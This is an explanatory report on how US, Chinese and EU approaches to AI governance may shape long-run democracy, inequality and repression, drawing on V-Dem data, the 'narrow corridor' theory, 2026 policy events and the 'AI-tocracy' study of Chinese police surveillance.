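# Authoritarian risk and inclusive prosperity as long-run outcomes of competing AI governance models

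## The outcomes defined

An AI governance model is the way a country or bloc has settled who owns artificial intelligence (AI), who directs it, who must answer for it and who gets the gains. The United States, China and the European Union have settled these questions differently, and researchers disagree about where each model leads over several decades. The feared outcomes are authoritarian control and fragmentation, and the hoped-for ones are democratic resilience and inclusive prosperity. People use all four terms loosely, so the terms need exact definitions before anyone can argue about what causes these outcomes.

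### The political outcomes

Authoritarian control is rule by people whom citizens can neither remove nor effectively constrain. Citizens remove rulers mostly through elections. Between elections, courts, legislatures and a free press constrain rulers by blocking or exposing unlawful orders. A country can lose one of these checks, removal or constraint, and keep the other, so a good measure needs a separate score for each.

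Varieties of Democracy (V-Dem), a research project at the University of Gothenburg in Sweden, does this with expert judgement. More than 4,200 scholars and country experts contribute ratings, which V-Dem combines into indices that run from 0 to 1. The Electoral Democracy Index (EDI) covers free and fair elections, suffrage, and freedom of expression and association. The Liberal Component Index (LCI) covers civil liberties, the rule of law, and the power of courts and legislature to check the executive. V-Dem merges the two into its best-known figure, the Liberal Democracy Index (LDI):

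LDI = 0.25 × EDI^1.585 + 0.25 × LCI + 0.5 × EDI^1.585 × LCI

A country needs high scores on both the EDI and the LCI to get a high LDI, because the last term of the formula multiplies the two. The exponent lowers middling electoral scores, so an EDI of 0.5 counts as about 0.33. In 2025, Singapore had an EDI of 0.43 and an LCI of 0.77, which give an LDI of 0.36.

Nord, Altman and colleagues (2026), in *Democracy Report 2026*, also sort 179 countries into four types:

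- Closed autocracies (35 countries) hold no multiparty elections for the executive.
- Electoral autocracies (57) hold them, but without enough freedom or fairness for a real contest.
- Electoral democracies (56) have free and fair elections.
- Liberal democracies (31) add working checks on the executive and equality before the law.

The two autocratic types come closest to authoritarian control, and about 74 per cent of the world's people live under them. This figure is uncertain because 21 countries are so close to the line between democracy and autocracy that measurement error could have led to their misclassification.

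The two checks give different results for the United States. The country's LDI fell from 0.75 to 0.57 in 2025, a drop of 24 per cent that took it from 20th to 51st place, according to the University of Gothenburg's *Democratic backsliding reaches Western democracies with US decline unprecedented*. Most of the fall came from weaker media freedom and from Congress's failure to hold the president to account. The ratings for the quality of elections did not change. Political scientists call this democratic backsliding: the gradual weakening of elections, courts, the press or civil liberties by an elected government. The American decline was unusually fast, but V-Dem still classes the country as an electoral democracy.

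Democratic resilience is a democracy's ability to resist a decline in its institutions, or to recover from one that has begun. A country may score 0.8 on the LDI because its institutions are tough or because nobody has yet attacked them, so a high score does not measure resilience. Researchers can assess resilience better by following what happens once a decline starts. V-Dem calls a decline that gives way to democratization within five years a U-turn, and Brazil and Poland are recent cases. Nord and colleagues report that of the ten countries in a U-turn in 2025, five avoided a breakdown of democracy and three restored it quickly after a breakdown. They also track bell-turns, in which a democratic advance flips into decline. Of 20 countries in a bell-turn, 14 had been democracies at some point and only four still were. These counts need some care, because a country can also leave the list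 of decliners by settling into stable autocracy, as Russia and Türkiye did.

Fragmentation is the loss of shared rules, either inside a state as private powers outgrow it or between states as they split into rival blocs. It has no standard index, and democracy scores are a poor substitute because a low score shows that liberal democracy is absent but not why. China and Yemen both scored 0.04 on the Liberal Democracy Index in 2025, yet the Chinese state dominates its society while the Yemeni state can barely govern. A better test inside a country is whether the government can collect taxes, enforce court rulings and keep armed groups in check. Between countries, the test is whether governments still accept each other's technical standards, trade and treaties.

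### Inclusive prosperity

Inclusive prosperity is economic growth that raises the incomes and security of most people, not only average income. The most direct test is median income, the income of the person in the middle of the distribution. If five households earn $20,000, $30,000, $40,000, $50,000 and $60,000 a year, their mean and median incomes are both $40,000. If the richest household's income then rises to $560,000, the mean rises to $140,000 but the median stays at $40,000.

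Economists who study automation track a different measure, the labour share, which is the part of national income that goes to people for their work. The rest goes to owners of capital. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics put the labour share at 53.0 per cent of output in the third quarter of 2026, the lowest figure in a series that begins in 1947. Indeed Hiring Lab, the research arm of a job-search site, puts it at about 65 per cent in the early 1950s.

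Workers' share of income falls whenever output per hour grows faster than pay per hour. UN News' *Tech progress, automation, AI, cut workers' share of wealth* (2024) reports worldwide figures from the International Labour Organization (ILO), the UN agency for work. Over the period studied, labour income grew by 53 per cent and productivity by 58 per cent, so workers' share fell to about 97 per cent of its starting level (1.53/1.58). The ILO warned that generative AI could add to the downward pressure on that share unless governments step in.

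A falling labour share does not prove that most people are worse off. In the quarter when the American share reached its record low, real hourly compensation was 1.0 per cent higher than a year before. But the fall does make ownership of capital matter more. Economists measure wealth concentration as the share of all wealth held by the richest 1 or 10 per cent. Suppose workers get 53 per cent of income and the richest tenth of households own 70 per cent of the capital. Those households receive about a third of all income from their capital alone. If everyone owned an equal share of the capital, the same labour share would be harmless. The labour share and wealth concentration therefore have to be read together. Neither shows how secure households are, meaning whether an illness or a lost job would ruin them. Measuring security requires separate data on savings and social insurance.

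### Four combinations

Politics and distribution are separate questions, and real countries fill all four boxes.

| Country | Combination | V-Dem regime type, 2025 | LDI | Egalitarian component |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Denmark | Free and broadly prosperous | Liberal democracy | 0.88 | 0.97 |
| South Africa | Free and unequal | Electoral democracy | 0.63 | 0.65 |
| Singapore | Unfree and prosperous | Electoral autocracy | 0.36 | 0.79 |
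| Eritrea | Unfree and poor | Closed autocracy | 0.01 | 0.41 |

The last column is V-Dem's rating of how equally a country's people enjoy legal protection, access to power and basic resources. It is no substitute for income data, since Cuba scores 0.74 and the far richer United States scores 0.57.

Denmark combines high wages with low inequality. South Africans have chosen their governments in free elections since 1994, and their courts have ruled against sitting presidents, but the country still has one of the widest income gaps on record. Free elections did not by themselves redistribute land, capital or jobs. Eritrea has held no national election since independence in 1993 and is one of the world's poorest countries.

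Singapore is a difficult case because it combines long one-party rule with widespread prosperity. One party has governed since 1959, and the country is among the richest in the world. Most households own a flat built by the state, though the large migrant workforce shares much less in this prosperity. Singapore's score for legal and institutional constraints is 0.77, slightly above the US score of 0.75. Its government is hard to remove but partly bound by law, so it has only one of the two features of authoritarian control. Singapore is therefore not evidence that full authoritarian control is compatible with broad prosperity.

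Four countries show that the combinations can exist, but not how common each one is or how long it lasts. That is still enough to rule out inferring one outcome from the other. A government could spread the gains from AI widely and remain beyond its citizens' control, and a country with honest elections could let nearly all the gains go to a few owners.

### The narrow corridor

In their 2019 book *The Narrow Corridor*, the economist Daron Acemoglu and the political scientist James Robinson present a widely used theory of how free societies survive. The corridor is the range in which state and society are both strong enough to check each other. They call the state "Leviathan", the philosopher Thomas Hobbes's name for it.

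1. People who live without a state still need protection from violence. They get it from custom, in what Acemoglu and Robinson call the "cage of norms". As MIT News explains in its account of the book, these social arrangements keep the peace at the price of restricting people.
2. A state can break the cage. It can enforce a common law and provide public goods that custom cannot.
3. A state strong enough to do that is also strong enough to oppress. Acemoglu and Robinson call the need to curb it the Gilgamesh problem, after the overbearing king of the Mesopotamian epic.
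4. Society therefore has to be strong enough to control the state. Robinson named the possible results in an interview, Prospect's *Everywhere people are interested in liberty*. Where the state dominates society, as in China, there is a despotic Leviathan. Where society dominates the state, as in Yemen or Lebanon, the Leviathan is absent. In between lies the shackled Leviathan, on which liberal democracy depends.
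5. The balance has to keep moving. New problems call for a more capable state, and a more capable state calls for a society better able to control it. A review from the Cato Institute, an American libertarian think tank, explains the name for this, the Red Queen effect: in Lewis Carroll's story, everybody has to run just to stay in place.

The corridor is narrow partly because officials and social groups both keep trying to expand their power. The right balance also differs with each country's history, so one country cannot simply copy another's institutions. And new technology can strengthen one side without anyone planning it. Industrialisation did so by gathering workers in factories, where they could organise and were harder to repress. Democratic states adapted with social insurance and collective bargaining.

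Catalyst's *Book Review* objects that Acemoglu and Robinson never properly define "society", although they expect citizens to keep pace with a growing state indefinitely. A standard economic reason to doubt that citizens will is that watching the state takes each of them time, and one person's effort rarely changes the result. The vague definition matters for AI because, if "society" includes large companies, a country where a few firms grow powerful counts as having a stronger society, even if ordinary citizens have lost power relative to both the firms and the state.

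Staying inside the corridor also does not guarantee inclusive prosperity. South Africa, for example, has contested elections and independent courts but extreme inequality.

### AI and the corridor

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, apply the theory to artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a system that does at least as well as the top tenth of skilled adults on most kinds of mental work. They think AGI could push a country out of the corridor on either side.

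The despotic path starts from what the anthropologist James C. Scott called legibility, the idea that a government can only regulate what it can see. AI that reads camera feeds and payment records lets a government see far more of life with less effort. Bullock and colleagues illustrate the result with a 2022 recall of Tesla's self-driving software. The software had learned from human drivers to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions, which is illegal but which police officers can choose to overlook. Once software did the driving, the regulator could see every instance, and it required full compliance. Much of ordinary freedom depends on rules not being fully enforced, so a government that could see every breach would gain power over people without passing new laws.

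On the absent path, AI spreads faster among companies, groups and individuals than among government agencies. Private actors use it to build financial structures that no inspector can follow, or to create synthetic identities. Billions of software agents acting for their users produce more activity than regulators can track. Organisations that run on AI agents may outcompete traditional hierarchies, and hostile groups could use the same tools to disrupt elections or coordinate an insurgency. The state still formally exists, but fewer people obey or rely on it.

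Either way, the effects reach government through three channels, and Bullock and colleagues see gains as well as dangers in each.

AI could take over tasks in government agencies that now need an official's judgement, at lower cost and larger scale, and it might be fairer. The US tax authority's automated system selects for audit people who receive a tax credit for low earners, because their returns are simple enough for fixed rules, and Black single mothers bear a disproportionate share of the audits. A more capable system could examine the complicated returns of the rich. But nobody can hold an AI system accountable by punishing it, as they could an official, and one flawed model used across many agencies would repeat its error in all of them.

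Bureaucracies have been moving from officials who meet the public towards centralised systems that process cases with little human discretion, and AGI could speed up that shift. Agencies might coordinate better and carry out the legislature's wishes more reliably, but a very small number of people would end up directing the whole bureaucracy unless someone builds in other points of control.

**Democratic input.** AI could help millions of citizens take part in deliberation, or give each of them a "digital twin", a model of their preferences that votes or comments on their behalf. But a twin might be inaccurate, and anyone who can manipulate the twins can distort what the public tells its government to do. People who let a model vote or comment for them may also lose something of value, even when it represents their views accurately.

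The paper carefully describes possible outcomes and acknowledges that nobody can fully anticipate AGI's effects. Its evidence about AI in government comes from more modest uses. When the US government began its inventory of AI uses in 2023, it listed over 1,000. These were mostly data processing and decision support, and none involved agents doing varied and complex work on their own.

A theory that permits both despotism and collapse also fits any outcome unless it specifies the conditions for each. Bullock and colleagues partly do this by pointing to the relative speed at which governments and private actors adopt AI, but they give no rates or thresholds. They also don't rule out a mixture, in which a government watches its citizens closely while depending on a few AI companies that it cannot control. An AI governance model matters here because it determines who gets the most capable systems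 first and on what terms.

### What "long-run" means

"Long-run" here means from about ten years to several decades. A shorter period would miss most political change. Nord and colleagues note that countries now turning autocratic have typically taken about a decade to fall as far as the United States fell in 2025, and that 175 of 179 LDI scores showed no statistically significant change that year. Economic shares move even more slowly. The American labour share took about seventy years to fall twelve points. A claim of lock-in, where a political order or set of values becomes very hard to change for a very long time, goes further and needs its own argument.

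No country has yet spent even a decade with AI as capable as these arguments assume, so nobody has observed the outcomes. Arguments about them rest on proposed mechanisms, such as cheaper surveillance or a falling need for workers, and on partial evidence from weaker systems and earlier technologies. Such an argument can be doubtful even if each of its premises is plausible. If a prediction of authoritarian control depends on four independent premises, each 80 per cent likely, the chance that all four hold is about 41 per cent. Other routes to the same outcome would raise the total probability, but their premises would also need checking.

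## How the United States, China and the European Union govern AI

In *Digital Empires* (2023), Anu Bradford, a law professor at Columbia University, divides the world's approaches to digital regulation into three. In the market-driven American model, companies decide what to build and the government intervenes little. In the state-driven Chinese model, the government uses technology to strengthen the economy and keep the Communist Party in power. In the rights-driven European model, the law protects individuals against both companies and governments.

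Bradford wrote mostly about social media, data and online commerce, before governments had done much about frontier models, the most capable AI models at a given time. Her typology also sorts countries by the aims of their rules, and those aims can differ from who ends up with the power. Four questions test this more directly. These are rough answers for late 2026:

| | United States | China | European Union |
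|---|---|---|---|
| Who owns the frontier models? | Private companies | Mostly private companies, under party direction | Mostly foreign companies |
| Who can compel the owners? | The president's administration, often informally | The party and its regulators | The European Commission and national regulators, under published law |
| What limits the state's own use? | The Constitution, courts and some older statutes | No independent body | Bans and other legal duties, with wide security exceptions |
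| Who gets the gains? | Mainly shareholders | Owners, subject to the party's wishes | Largely shareholders abroad |

### The United States

Bradford's label "market-driven" still fits the ownership of American AI. The main developers are OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceX, which absorbed Elon Musk's xAI. Congress has passed no general law on AI, and the law firm Paul Weiss finds only executive orders, a security memorandum and export control directives.

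President Trump has resisted stricter AI rules. In January 2025 he cancelled an order that required developers of powerful models to give the government their safety test results, as the Harvard philosopher Mathias Risse recounts in *A Commentary on Why Global AI Governance is Failing Human Rights*. But in June 2026 his administration forced a company to take two frontier models offline.

The episode began on 2 June with the White House's executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), in which Trump declared that "we refuse to stifle this innovation with overly burdensome regulation". Under the order, the director of the National Security Agency uses classified tests of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". Developers can give the government access to such a model for up to 30 days before they release it to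 other trusted partners. Participation is voluntary, and the order expressly rules out using it to create a licensing requirement.

A week later Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, a version for general use of its more restricted model Mythos 5. The government had already seen a preview, but on 12 June, after reports that users could bypass Fable's safeguards, the Commerce Department used its export control powers to order Anthropic to cut off access for all foreign nationals. The order covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees, as Sobhan (2026) reports in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*. Anthropic had 90 minutes to comply, according to the law firm HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026). It had no way to tell citizens from foreigners, so it shut both models down for everybody. The department lifted the controls on 30 June.

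No government had used export controls in this way before, and Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) called the order "unprecedented". In the same month, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the government's request. Axios' *Trump administration lifts restrictions on Anthropic's Fable 5* (2026) described the result as "an ad hoc regulatory environment".

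The American government can quickly compel the owners of frontier models to act, but no published rule sets out in advance what will trigger an order. The voluntary scheme is therefore less voluntary than it looks, because a developer that stays out has reason to fear a last-minute export control. Anthropic negotiated instead of suing, and HSF Kramer suggests that other companies may do better by following its example, but if they all do, courts will rarely decide whether such orders are legal. One customer, Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, has sued over its loss of access.

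On 29 September, Trump and the heads of the leading AI companies signed a voluntary accord. The companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an independent auditor and have a board committee read the auditor's reports. Trump called the accord "morally binding", as Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard (2026) report in *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*. The signatories left open whether to turn these steps into law later.

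Five days later, he announced a task force, the "Super Intelligence Force", to coordinate federal policy. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, leads it. Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) also lists the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon's chief technology officer and the head of the federal personnel office as members. They report to Trump and his chief of staff. The government has also bought equity stakes in some technology companies, including Intel. "Market-driven" is a poor description of this approach, although the companies still choose what to build.

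In the United States, the Constitution, the courts and laws for particular sectors, such as those on health records and credit reports, limit the government's own use of AI. The country has no comprehensive federal privacy law, and Risse points out that the sector laws suit a world in which each industry kept its own data. AI systems are useful to a government partly because they combine data from many sectors.

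The Constitution also restrains the government much more than it restrains companies. In the Foundation for American Innovation's *AI and Leviathan* (2023), Samuel Hammond argues that the most intrusive monitoring will therefore shift to the private sector. He imagines an AI lie detector that is almost never wrong. The Fifth Amendment would stop the police from forcing it on a suspect, but an employer could secretly run it on a recording of a worker's face. Federal law restricts lie detector tests at work, but a worker who doesn't know about the test would have little chance to complain.

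A company can impose its own limits by refusing to sell its models for certain uses. The administration has proposed contract terms that would end these limits and let agencies use the AI they buy for any lawful purpose. Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon began when the company would not drop its restrictions on domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, according to the Brennan Center, a legal institute in New York.

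Rugaber and colleagues note that AI investment has lifted the stock market and increased the value of higher-income Americans' investment accounts. For any gains from AI, people without shares depend on wages, cheaper or better services, and what Congress decides to tax and spend.

### China

Most of China's leading AI developers, such as Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek, are legally private companies, but private ownership protects them less from the state than it would elsewhere. In November 2020 regulators stopped the share sale of Ant Group, a payments company, two days before trading was due to start and shortly after its founder, Jack Ma, publicly criticised them.

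The Chinese government has also written more specific rules for AI than the American government has. Since 2022, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, has required companies to register recommendation algorithms that could influence public opinion or mobilise people. Companies file each algorithm's type, its use and a self-assessment of its risks, and the regulator publishes a list of registered algorithms.

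In 2023 China's regulator extended registration to generative AI and added a security assessment. Hammond noted when the draft rules came out that they prohibited any content that "subverts state power" or "undermines national unity". The final rules kept these prohibitions but narrowed the scope to services offered to the public in mainland China, so a laboratory can develop a model without approval if it doesn't offer it to the Chinese public. The party controls what reaches citizens while leaving companies fairly free to compete on technology.

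Risse describes three broader Chinese statutes: a 2017 law on cybersecurity and two laws from 2021, one on data security and one on personal information. On paper, the law on personal information resembles European data protection law. These laws give citizens some protection against companies that misuse their data but very little against the state, because all three yield to "national security" and "social stability" and no independent body checks what officials do with the data.

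China's social credit system is a collection of local experiments, compliance systems for companies and national blacklists for specific offences, rather than a single national score for each citizen. Cities such as Shanghai and Shenzhen also have their own, somewhat more permissive AI rules. Risse argues, however, that the central party authorises these experiments and can end them. He cites Hong Kong, which had common-law courts and a free press until the national security law of 2020 overrode both when they obstructed the party.

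Risse also credits the Chinese government with lifting hundreds of millions of people out of poverty, and he believes that the party is sincerely committed to the public good. The party can also redirect private profits. After Xi Jinping called for "common prosperity" in 2021, Alibaba pledged 100 billion yuan (about $15 billion) to the cause. But citizens had no right to that money and no vote on how Alibaba should spend it, so they cannot insist on a share if the party's priorities change.

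### The European Union

The European Union's main instrument is the AI Act of 2024, which sorts AI systems by risk. The European Commission's *AI Act* page sets out four tiers:

- Unacceptable risk: nine banned practices, including social scoring, scraping the internet to build facial recognition databases, and emotion recognition at work or school.
- High risk: uses such as sorting job applications, marking exams, scoring credit and controlling critical infrastructure. Providers have to meet requirements on data quality, transparency and human oversight.
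- Limited risk: mainly duties to be open about AI, for instance by telling people that they are talking to a chatbot.
- Minimal or no risk: everything else, which the Act leaves alone.

A separate chapter covers general-purpose models, including the large language models behind chatbots. Its duties took effect in August 2025, but the Commission could enforce them only from 2 August 2026, according to Euronews' *EU rules on AI models become enforceable* (2026). The Commission can now fine a model's developer up to 3 per cent of its worldwide turnover and can order a company to withdraw a model from the European market.

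The high-risk duties are the larger part of the Act, and most of them do not apply yet. The duties for hiring, credit and similar uses were due to apply from August 2026, but a 2026 amendment, the Digital Omnibus on AI, delayed them to 2 December 2027. For AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices and machinery, the amendment moved the date from August 2027 to 2 August 2028. The European Parliament approved the amendment in June by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to its press release *AI Act* (2026).

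The official reason was that the technical standards were late. A company that follows a harmonised standard is legally presumed to comply with the Act, so companies want the standards before they redesign anything. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated by its research service, traces the delay. The Commission asked the European standards bodies for the texts in May 2023. They missed deadlines in April and August 2025 and published the first standard, on quality management, only in October 2026. The Commission has not requested standards for general-purpose models. It points developers to a code of practice, which does not carry the same legal presumption.

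Critics of the Act disagree about what the amendment achieved. In *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, Raposo (2026) argues that the Act overregulates high-risk systems and calls the changes "more cosmetic than real", because companies will face much the same demands later. People who want the protections object instead to the delay, because a job applicant whom an algorithm rejects in early 2027 will not have them. Lawmakers also added one ban, effective December 2026, on "nudifier" apps and other AI that produces child abuse material or intimate images without consent.

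The Act binds governments as well as companies, so "rights-driven" is accurate in this respect. It bans officials from running social scoring and restricts police use of live facial recognition in public places. Risse notes that it still permits a good deal of AI in policing and border control and has broad national security exceptions. Police and migration authorities also benefit from the delay, because many of their systems are in the high-risk tier.

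Europe's weakness is its dependence on AI owned by foreign companies. It has Mistral, a French developer of large language models, but American and Chinese companies build most frontier models, and the Heinrich Böll Foundation's *The path to digital autonomy* describes a heavy dependence on American companies for cloud computing too. The Commission can order a company to change or withdraw a model, but it cannot make a company or the American government keep supplying one. In June 2026, Europeans lost access to Anthropic's best models because of an order in which no European official had a say. Riso (2026) writes in *Who benefits from AI depends on how it is governed* that the order showed a foreign government can withdraw Europe's access to advanced AI "at a stroke".

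Foreign ownership also limits how much of the gains from AI Europe can redistribute. Europe has strong labour law and social insurance. Riso points to the Industrial Revolution, when real wages lagged behind productivity for decades until such institutions spread the benefits. But a welfare state can redistribute only income that it can tax, and much of the profit from the AI that Europeans use goes to shareholders outside Europe.

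### The AI trilemma

In *Democracy, Control, or Competitiveness*, Fortunato (2026) argues that no major power combines democratic accountability, public control of strategic infrastructure and technological competitiveness. The United States is competitive, but private companies control its infrastructure. China has control and competitiveness but lacks democratic accountability. Europe has the most ambitious rules but depends on technology that others design and own.

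Fortunato argues that a few companies control the enormous computing power, data and specialised chips that frontier AI needs. A company with better models attracts more users, whose data then improve its models, so newcomers struggle to catch up. A government that wants to lead in AI comes to depend on these companies, while they depend on it for subsidies and protection against foreign rivals. Fortunato calls this "mutual capture". Officials also lose the expertise to regulate systems that they neither build nor run. He adds that if models become cheap and widely available, the companies lose the advantage that made the state need them.

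Risse sets out a similar trilemma between the practical power to enforce rules on the main developers ("governance reach"), technological power at home, and a commitment to human rights that binds both state and market. He finds that each bloc has at most two of these. The difference between the two versions matters for judging the United States. The country still lacks public control if that means public ownership, but the events of June suggest that it has plenty if the term means being able to make companies obey. In that case, its problem is that Congress and the courts have little influence over how the administration uses this power.

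In a strict trilemma, any two goals can be achieved together, but never all three. Neither version meets that definition. According to Fortunato, Europe lacks both public control and competitiveness. Risse says a country could in principle meet all three of his conditions.

A single counterexample would show that the three goals are compatible. No country qualifies in frontier AI today, but some come close:

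- Taiwan is a democracy whose government put up almost half of the founding capital of TSMC, now the leading maker of advanced chips. It keeps only about 6 per cent, however, which is influence more than control, and Taiwan does not build frontier models.
- Switzerland's public universities released a language model, Apertus, in 2025 and trained it on a public supercomputer. The model is accountable and public but well behind the frontier.
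- The United States itself met most of the conditions in another field. From 1947 a civilian commission owned the country's nuclear materials and production plants, a committee of Congress supervised it, and the country led the world in nuclear technology. Secrecy made the supervision thinner than it sounds, because voters knew little of what the committee knew.

The nuclear case differs from AI mainly in who paid. The American government financed the nuclear plants from the beginning, so it never had to take them from anyone. Private investors have paid for most AI data centres and models, so a government that now wanted control would have to buy, seize or regulate them. The trilemma therefore describes three blocs at one moment and doesn't show that the three goals are incompatible.

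### Whether the models are converging

Some evidence suggests that the three blocs' governance models are converging, which would make the choice between them matter less. American officials now examine some frontier models before release, as Chinese regulators do with chatbots. The EU has moved closer from the opposite direction. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) describes a turn from regulation towards innovation, with risks for democratic oversight, and the delay to the AI Act is consistent with this. *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, describes decisions about who may use American models as moving out of open politics and into security agencies.

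In September 2026, UN Secretary-General António Guterres described nearly the opposite shift, warning of "an extraordinary transfer of power away from governments" to a few companies and individuals (Hendrix 2026, *At the UN and in Washington, Leaders Clash on Approach to AI*). Both descriptions can be true, because governments now have a smaller role in building AI but have gained some control over access to it.

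The three systems seem less similar in their details. Chinese regulators check whether a chatbot might produce forbidden political content, whereas the American tests concern hacking. The EU has postponed duties but kept its bans and added another. The systems differ most in what people can do about a decision they dislike. Legion could sue the American government. European legislators voted on the delay in public, and voters can replace them. A Chinese company that loses its registration can appeal only to bodies that answer to the party.

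The blocs have converged most on the second question, who can compel the owners, because all three now treat frontier AI as too important to leave to companies alone. They have converged much less on what limits the state, which matters more for the risk of authoritarian control. Europe's position also differs because it has to worry about pressure from both the United States and China. In a debate between Bradford and the analyst Noah Barkin that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) published, the case against China is that its hold over industrial supply chains makes it a greater threat to Europe than an America "in disarray".

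### Models and existing institutions

If China ends up with authoritarian control, the United States with concentrated wealth and Europe with resilient democracy, their AI governance models may not be the cause. Older political institutions may have produced both the models and the outcomes. The Communist Party had ruled China for seven decades before it began registering algorithms, and it designed the registry to suit its rule. European courts protected privacy long before the AI Act.

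Two comparisons suggest that institutions matter more. EU digital law applies in both Denmark and Hungary, yet V-Dem has for years classed Denmark as a liberal democracy and Hungary as an electoral autocracy. America's democracy score fell sharply in 2025, although the same kind of private companies still owned the models. Hammond makes a related point by comparing Switzerland and Afghanistan. Power is spread widely in both mountainous countries, but in Switzerland it runs through a working federal state, while in Afghanistan it has often run through clans and armed groups.

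These comparisons are limited because they come from years when AI did little of a government's work. An AI governance model could still change the institutions that produced it. The American scheme of June 2026 gives the executive early access to the models rated most capable by a classified test, but gives Congress and the courts nothing equivalent. If such models become important for governing, Congress and the courts will know less than the executive they are supposed to check. The danger in the European model is that rules take effect years after the technology has spread, when companies and agencies may already depend on systems that the rules would have changed.

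Researchers could separate the effects of a country's AI governance model from those of its political institutions if the model changed while the courts, press and legislature stayed the same. Of the three blocs, only the United States changed its model sharply in 2026. Its institutions had begun to weaken a year earlier, so even there it will be hard to tell which change caused which outcomes.

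## Whether AI makes repression cheaper and more effective

Older institutions may explain much of how countries differ, but AI could still strengthen whichever government controls it. The most common argument that it favours authoritarian control is about the cost of watching people. It has four premises:

1. Watching a whole population used to take so many watchers that few governments could do it thoroughly.
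2. AI can do most of the watchers' work.
3. Cheaper watching deters dissent or lets the police stop it early.
4. Governments that buy these tools therefore stay in power longer.

Any of these can be true without the next one being true. A government might watch everybody cheaply but learn little, or it might suppress ordinary protests and still be overthrown by an exceptional one.

### What watching costs

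In 1989 the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, employed about 91,000 people and ran more than 170,000 informants in a country of some 16 million, or roughly one watcher for every 60 people. Most governments have had to manage with far fewer, but even this many did not keep East Germany's government from falling that year.

Much of the watchers' labour went into reading, listening and matching names, which AI can do. If a million people each write 1,000 words a day in messages and posts, and one official can read 50,000 words a day, the government needs 20,000 officials to read it all. A language model that costs 20 cents per million words could read it for $200 a day. This excludes the cost of intercepting the messages and acting on what they contain.

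*From Democracies to Autocracies* (2026) describes the savings in cost and labour from AI as "dramatic", and a few recent cases illustrate them. Axios' *Governments are turning to Claude to automate spying* (2026) reports that people linked to the governments of Mali, China and Iran used Anthropic's Claude models for surveillance. In Mali, a single consultant to the national security authorities built a system that collects mobile phone data. *ChatGPT as a Surveillance Assistant* (2026) recounts a case OpenAI called Operation Peer Review, in which users asked ChatGPT to debug a tool for monitoring social media. The users, whom OpenAI later banned, also had it draft promotional material about sending the tool's findings to Chinese embassies and to agents who monitor protests abroad.

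These are a handful of cases, and the companies picked them. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes its examples as the most notable cases rather than typical misuse. Building a surveillance system also falls far short of crushing an opposition movement. But the people in Anthropic's surveillance cases used its Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models, not the more capable Fable and Mythos, so withholding those two models would have made no difference. Anthropic could cut these users off, but nobody can cut off the users of an open-weight model, because its developer publishes the trained parameters and anyone with the hardware can run and alter it.

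### The "AI-tocracy" study

The best evidence on whether surveillance AI reduces dissent comes from China. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, combined three sets of data:

- 9,267 protests, demands and threats in China between 2014 and 2020, from a database that extracts events from news reports.
- About three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019.
- A list of 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial recognition AI, with the software they registered and exported.

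Matching the companies to the contracts gave 28,023 purchases by the police and other security agencies. In one, a city police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system to cover at least 30 million people.

The researchers first asked whether unrest leads the police to buy AI. They compared each prefecture, an administrative area below the province, with itself over time. When unrest rose by one standard deviation, a measure of how much a quantity typically varies, purchases of facial recognition AI rose by 0.20 standard deviations in the next quarter. Purchases had risen only slightly before the unrest, so the police seem to have been reacting to it.

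A third factor, such as a changing local economy, could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so the researchers used the weather to address this. When people are protesting elsewhere in China, a thunderstorm can affect whether a protest also happens in a particular city, but it gives the police no separate reason to buy software months later. The researchers used a statistical procedure to select the combinations of weather and unrest elsewhere that best predicted local unrest. Using only the unrest these combinations predicted, they got a larger estimate of about 0.38.

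Finding out whether the AI then reduced unrest is harder. Restless places buy more of it, so a simple comparison would make AI look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues asked instead whether the same protest-prone weather led to less unrest where the police already had more AI. Their main estimate amounts to this:

effect of protest-prone weather on unrest = 0.92 − 0.23 × stock of police AI

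The weather's effect is 0.92 in a prefecture with an average stock and 0.69, about a quarter lower, in one with a stock one standard deviation above average. Where the police had bought both AI and high-resolution cameras, the effect fell by at least half. Cameras alone made no detectable difference, which makes sense if the police had too few people to look at the pictures.

Police departments also hired fewer people a year after buying AI, and more of the new recruits went to desk jobs instead of patrols. This is better evidence than any single case that AI replaces people who do surveillance, although it covers only new hires, not the total size of the force.

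The researchers tested several other explanations for the fall in unrest. AI bought by public bodies outside the security services, such as hospitals and schools, had no similar effect, so the result does not just reflect modern or competent local government. Past unrest and local leaders' career ambitions did not explain it either.

The margin of error on the main estimate is wide enough that the true reduction could be anything from almost nothing to about half, though some versions with more controls give slightly firmer results. The amount of AI that the police had already bought was also not random, unlike the weather. And the data on unrest come from news reports, so police who are good at stopping protests might also be good at keeping them out of the news. The researchers reply that Chinese censors have generally not targeted reports of local unrest. They also found similar results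 for protests, demands and threats, which differ in how sensitive they are.

The study's title refers to a loop between repression and innovation. After a company won its first security contract from a prefecture with above-average unrest, it produced about ten more software products over the next two years, an increase of 49 per cent. About half of the extra products were for commercial customers. A likely reason is that police contracts give companies large amounts of government data, which they can use to train other products. These companies were also about three times as likely to start exporting as companies whose first contract came from another part of the government in a similarly restless place. In this industry, the demand for repression helped to pay for innovation, which economists have often expected autocracy to stifle. The study covers only facial recognition companies, so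 it does not show whether the contracts drew talent away from other kinds of AI.

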